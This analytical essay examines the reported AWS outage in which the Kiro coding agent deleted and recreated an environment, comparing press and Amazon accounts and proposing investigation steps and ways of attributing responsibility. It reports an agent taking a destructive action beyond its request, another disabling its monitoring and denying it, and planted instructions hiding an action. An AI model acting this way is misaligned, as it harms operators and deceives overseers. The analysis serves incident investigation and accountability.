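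The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026) cites four people familiar with the matter, who described a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers hadn't needed the usual approval from a second person.

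In a public reply, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The problem was a misconfigured role, a set of AWS permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. Amazon also said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and that no customers contacted AWS about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

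The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest:

| Question | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the permission? | An engineer, whose permissions Kiro shared | An engineer, whose role was too broad |
| What executed the deletion? | Kiro, by implication | No direct answer, though Amazon acknowledges that AI tools were involved |
| What chose it? | Kiro | No direct answer |
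| Who should have required review? | A second person would normally approve such changes | Kiro asks its user by default; AWS made peer review mandatory afterward |

Amazon and the newspaper's sources agree about the permission but mostly answer different questions about Kiro's choice. Amazon explains why the deletion was possible, while the sources explain why it happened. A person using the same role could have deleted the environment but might not have chosen to. Either a narrower role or a less drastic choice by Kiro would have prevented the deletion.

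Amazon's position resembles Hardy's view of the Tymshare compiler, in which the fault lay in an earlier grant of permission. But the compiler wrote to the file a customer named. An agent often has several ways to do a task, so how it chooses among them needs its own explanation.

### Where the accounts conflict

The accounts conflict most clearly over another incident. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon Q Developer, an older AI tool, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event took place elsewhere in Amazon. Both sides therefore agree that it occurred but still dispute which part of the company it affected.

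The accounts also differ on approval. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro by default "requests authorisation before taking any action", but a senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Both could be true if someone had changed the default.

Kiro's documentation doesn't settle this. Kiro's *Privacy and security* (August 2026) says that every command needs approval by default, but also that the default mode, Autopilot, applies file changes immediately. Kiro's *Autopilot* (May 2026) says Kiro runs commands "without asking for approval at each step". If Kiro worked this way in December 2025, Amazon's phrase "any action" was too broad, at least for file edits. It may have worked differently then, because Kiro's *Capability-based permissions* describes a newer system that has replaced the list of trusted commands.

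That older list could also make an approval hard to interpret. It matched only the start of a command, so a user who trusted `aws *` would have approved commands that delete resources as well as those that list them. Kiro's *Managing tool permissions* advises users of the command-line version to require confirmation for the AWS tool when they work with production resources, which live services depend on.

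The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that adding peer review only after the incident fits poorly with Amazon's explanation of user error. The objection is weak because peer review also catches human mistakes. Still, the new rule suggests that AWS thought a second reviewer could help prevent a repeat. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

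### Records that would settle the dispute

AWS should have most of the necessary records, but the public has almost none of them:

| Disputed point | Record that would help | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| How the role differed from what AWS intended | The role's permissions in December and their change history | No |
| Whose credentials deleted the environment | AWS's log of requests | No |
| Whether Kiro sent the request | Kiro's session log, matched to process and request logs | No |
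| Whether anyone approved it | Kiro's settings that day, with any prompts and answers | No; only later documentation |
| Whether a rule required a second person | The review policy then in force | No |
| Where the second incident happened | The internal incident report | No |

AWS wrote an internal report on the cause of the December disruption, but TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the company never published it. AWS publishes about one full report of this kind a year, according to The Stack.

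Public incident databases can't fill the gap. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) labels the event a malfunction of an AI system. Its AI-generated summary says that Kiro made "unauthorized changes", although the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes. A researcher who counted AI malfunctions from such entries would treat a disputed claim as fact. The newspaper repeated its account in March in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, but that isn't further evidence.

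### An order for the investigation

The public argument over Kiro began with blame. An investigator with access to AWS's records could leave that question until last:

1. **Preserve the records.** Copy the logs, the agent's session and settings, the role's permissions and every draft of the incident report. Drafts matter because people revise them. Fortune (2026) describes an internal Amazon document about separate incidents that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. CNBC reported that someone removed the reference to AI before a meeting. That could have been a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment, and an investigator would need both versions to find out.

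2. **Identify the permission used.** Find the deletion request in CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* explains that an entry shows which identity and credentials made the request and how the requester obtained any temporary credentials. Then check what the role allowed at that moment, since AWS may have corrected it afterward.

3. **Rebuild the execution chain.** Work back from the request to the process that sent it, and from there to Kiro or a person. Kiro might have sent the request itself or written a script that something else ran later. Process lineage alone could miss the second case, so the investigator should also trace files.

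4. **Find the instruction or content that led to the action.** Read the engineer's request and whatever Kiro had read before the deletion, including project files and error messages. In a separate case at Amazon's retail business, Amazon said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The execution chain there would probably lead to the engineer and stop, without reaching the wiki.

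5. **Compare the action with what people had authorized.** The role allowed the deletion, but the engineer's request may not have covered it. A request to fix a fault, for example, doesn't clearly include deleting the environment. Company rules are a separate check, because an engineer could have wanted the deletion and still needed a colleague's approval.

6. **Consider who could have prevented it.** Candidates include whoever configured the role, the engineer who chose Kiro's settings, the managers who set the review rules and the developers who decided when Kiro must ask. Judge each by what they knew or should have known in December, not by what the outage later revealed.

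Step 2 can identify a role without identifying the person using it. AWS offers a field called source identity that can record who that person is. A value set at the start of a session appears in every later request, even if the session switches to another role, as an AWS example shows. But AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* says that AWS doesn't control the value, so an organization has to make sure that users can't choose a false one. If Kiro worked in a session the engineer had already opened, its requests would carry the engineer's value. A separate session for Kiro could carry a value that named both Kiro and the engineer.

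### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

An investigator could also ask the agent what it did and why, but its answer may be false. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported that an agent removed a monitoring integration and then told the user it hadn't.

An agent can give a wrong explanation of its action without trying to deceive. The model writes the explanation afterward, from whatever text it has at that point. If the software has dropped the earlier part of the session, the model may have no record of the action and still produce a plausible reason for it. The wording of the question can also influence the answer. A model asked "Why did you skip the review?" may explain a skipped review even if no rule required one. If planted instructions caused the action, they could also tell the agent to hide it.

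A tool call that the agent's software logged at the time is better evidence than the agent's later explanation, because an investigator can compare the call with CloudTrail records. Reasoning the model wrote before the call can suggest a motive but doesn't prove what caused the choice. The later explanation still helps the investigator decide where to look. If Kiro mentioned a particular error message, for instance, the investigator could check whether it appears in the log.

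The best-known detail of the Kiro case, the phrase "delete and recreate the environment", has a similar weakness. The Financial Times puts it in quotation marks but doesn't specify whether the words came from Kiro's output, the internal report or one of the four people.

### The SARC attribution record

Much of this work would be easier if the agent's software recorded responsibility-related facts at the time of each action. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes a system that checks an agent's actions against declared rules and attaches an attribution record to each one. The name stands for State, Action Space, Reward and Constraints. The record has six fields:

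*α* = ⟨**P**, planner, executor, tool, auth, *C*(eval)⟩

Public sources allow only a partial record for the Cost Explorer deletion:

| Field | Meaning | Cost Explorer deletion |
|---|---|---|
| **P** | The chain from the original principal through each agent | An unnamed engineer, then Kiro; **any sub-agents unknown** |
| planner | The agent that selected the action | Kiro, according to the Financial Times; **unconfirmed by Amazon** |
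| executor | The agent that issued the tool call | Probably Kiro; **unconfirmed** |
| tool | The tool it called | **Unknown** |
| auth | The authority shared by everyone in the chain | The engineer's role; **exact permissions unknown** |
| *C*(eval) | The rules checked, with their results | **Unknown**; reportedly no second approval required |

Separate fields for planner and executor are useful here because people often conflate the two in the public dispute. However, none of the six fields identifies the text that led the planner to its choice, so an investigator would have to look for it elsewhere in the log.

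The auth field comes from an intersection, as in the Android defense IPC Inspection:

auth = authority(engineer) ∩ authority(Kiro)

If Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer, as the newspaper reported, intersecting the two sets would have removed nothing. The record would then accurately show that the deletion was within Kiro's authority, but not that AWS had meant the role to be narrower.

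SARC could have stopped the deletion if AWS had given Kiro narrower permissions or declared a rule that a person must approve deletions in production. Under such a rule, SARC pauses the action and cancels it if nobody answers in time. Without either safeguard, the deletion could still have gone ahead, though with a complete record of it.

Besanson also built a program that checks these records against the declared rules. In 50 simulated runs of a purchasing task, each with 1,000 orders, it found no missing checks or empty attribution chains. This is good evidence that the records matched the rules in the simulation, but not that an organization would write the right rules. Besanson warns that a system can produce clean records even when its specification is wrong.

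### A formula for responsibility

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, try to go from records to shares of responsibility. They begin with causal contribution. Call the harm *ω*, the sequence of events *τ* and a party *p*. The party's contribution is:

*κ*(*p*) = Pr[*ω* | *τ*] − Pr[*ω* | *τ* without *p*'s decisions]

A party's share of responsibility, *ρ*(*p*), is proportional to *κ*(*p*) if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Institutions that could have closed a gap through measures such as standards, monitoring or compensation also get a share, and all the shares add up to 1.

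Here is how this could work for Cost Explorer, with invented probabilities. Assume that the outage was certain given what happened, that all three decisions were foreseeable and that institutions receive no share:

| Decision | Chance of the outage without it | *κ* | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the role broad permissions | 0% | 1.0 | 37% |
| Building Kiro so that it could choose this deletion | 10% | 0.9 | 33% |
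| Not requiring a second approval | 20% | 0.8 | 30% |

The contributions add up to 2.7 because preventing any one of these decisions would probably have prevented the outage. Dividing each contribution by 2.7 gives the shares.

The results depend heavily on guesses. The 20% assumes that a second engineer would usually have rejected the deletion. If most reviewers would have approved it, and the outage had an 80% chance of happening anyway, the last share falls from 30% to about 10%. Foreseeability has an even larger effect because it is all or nothing. If Kiro's developers couldn't reasonably have foreseen the deletion, their share drops from 33% to zero. One senior AWS employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable", but that is a single opinion, given after the event.

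The formula also doesn't determine the institutions' share of responsibility. Halving all three shares in the table would leave 50% for institutions and still satisfy the model's conditions. Choosing between 0% and 50% requires a judgment about institutions as well as the probabilities.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe *κ* directly. Their experiments show that software can often predict from the early steps of a task whether an agent is about to fail. Such predictions are useful for stopping an agent in time, but they don't measure how much one party contributed to the failure. In their worked "incident", a web-browsing benchmark, they attribute a badly chosen search to the developer of a skill and a detour to an outside search engine to the platform operator. Both assignments are plausible, but they come from the researchers' interpretation, not the formula.

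Numerical shares of blame are therefore not justified for the Cost Explorer case, because they would make guesses look like measurements. AWS could measure how often Kiro chooses deletion by restoring a copy of the environment and giving the same version of Kiro the same task 100 times. If Kiro chose deletion in 30 runs, that would be good evidence that testing could have revealed the risk, but it wouldn't determine how much blame the developers deserve compared with whoever configured the role.

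The model is more useful as a list of questions. An investigator using it must state what each party decided, what would probably have happened if it had decided differently, and what it could have foreseen. The investigator can answer in words and mark the uncertain answers.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Investigators can name software as a cause of harm. If the logs showed that Kiro chose and executed the deletion, Kiro would be one of the outage's causes, along with the broad access role. An outage can have both causes, although the phrase "user error, not AI error" presents them as alternatives.

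Moral responsibility depends on what people knew, what they controlled and what others could reasonably expect of them. "User error" is ambiguous because the engineer who used the role may not have been the person who configured it. An engineer who didn't know how broad the role was deserves less blame than one who knew and let Kiro work unsupervised. Amazon hasn't said publicly who configured the role or what the engineer knew.

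Hu and colleagues assign responsibility for each component's contribution to whoever developed, deployed or maintained it, and none to the software itself. In this case that is nearly always Amazon, which built Kiro, employed the engineers and ran Cost Explorer. Whether user error or AI error caused the outage therefore makes little difference to which company should answer to Cost Explorer customers. The distinction matters more to companies thinking of buying Kiro, which need to know how often it makes such choices.

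If one of those companies had the same outage, responsibility would be harder to assign. In Kiro's documentation, AWS gives users "full responsibility" for configuring trusted commands carefully. Whether that division is fair depends partly on how clearly AWS explains the risk in the product and how safe the defaults are.

Legal responsibility also depends on factors such as the contract, the applicable law, the losses and what each side can prove. Hu and colleagues score law and morality separately and let people set the weight of each, which makes disagreements about values visible. But a combined score can't replace a legal decision. A contract might limit what a company owes for an outage caused by its own carelessness, while some laws make a company liable even when nobody there was at fault.
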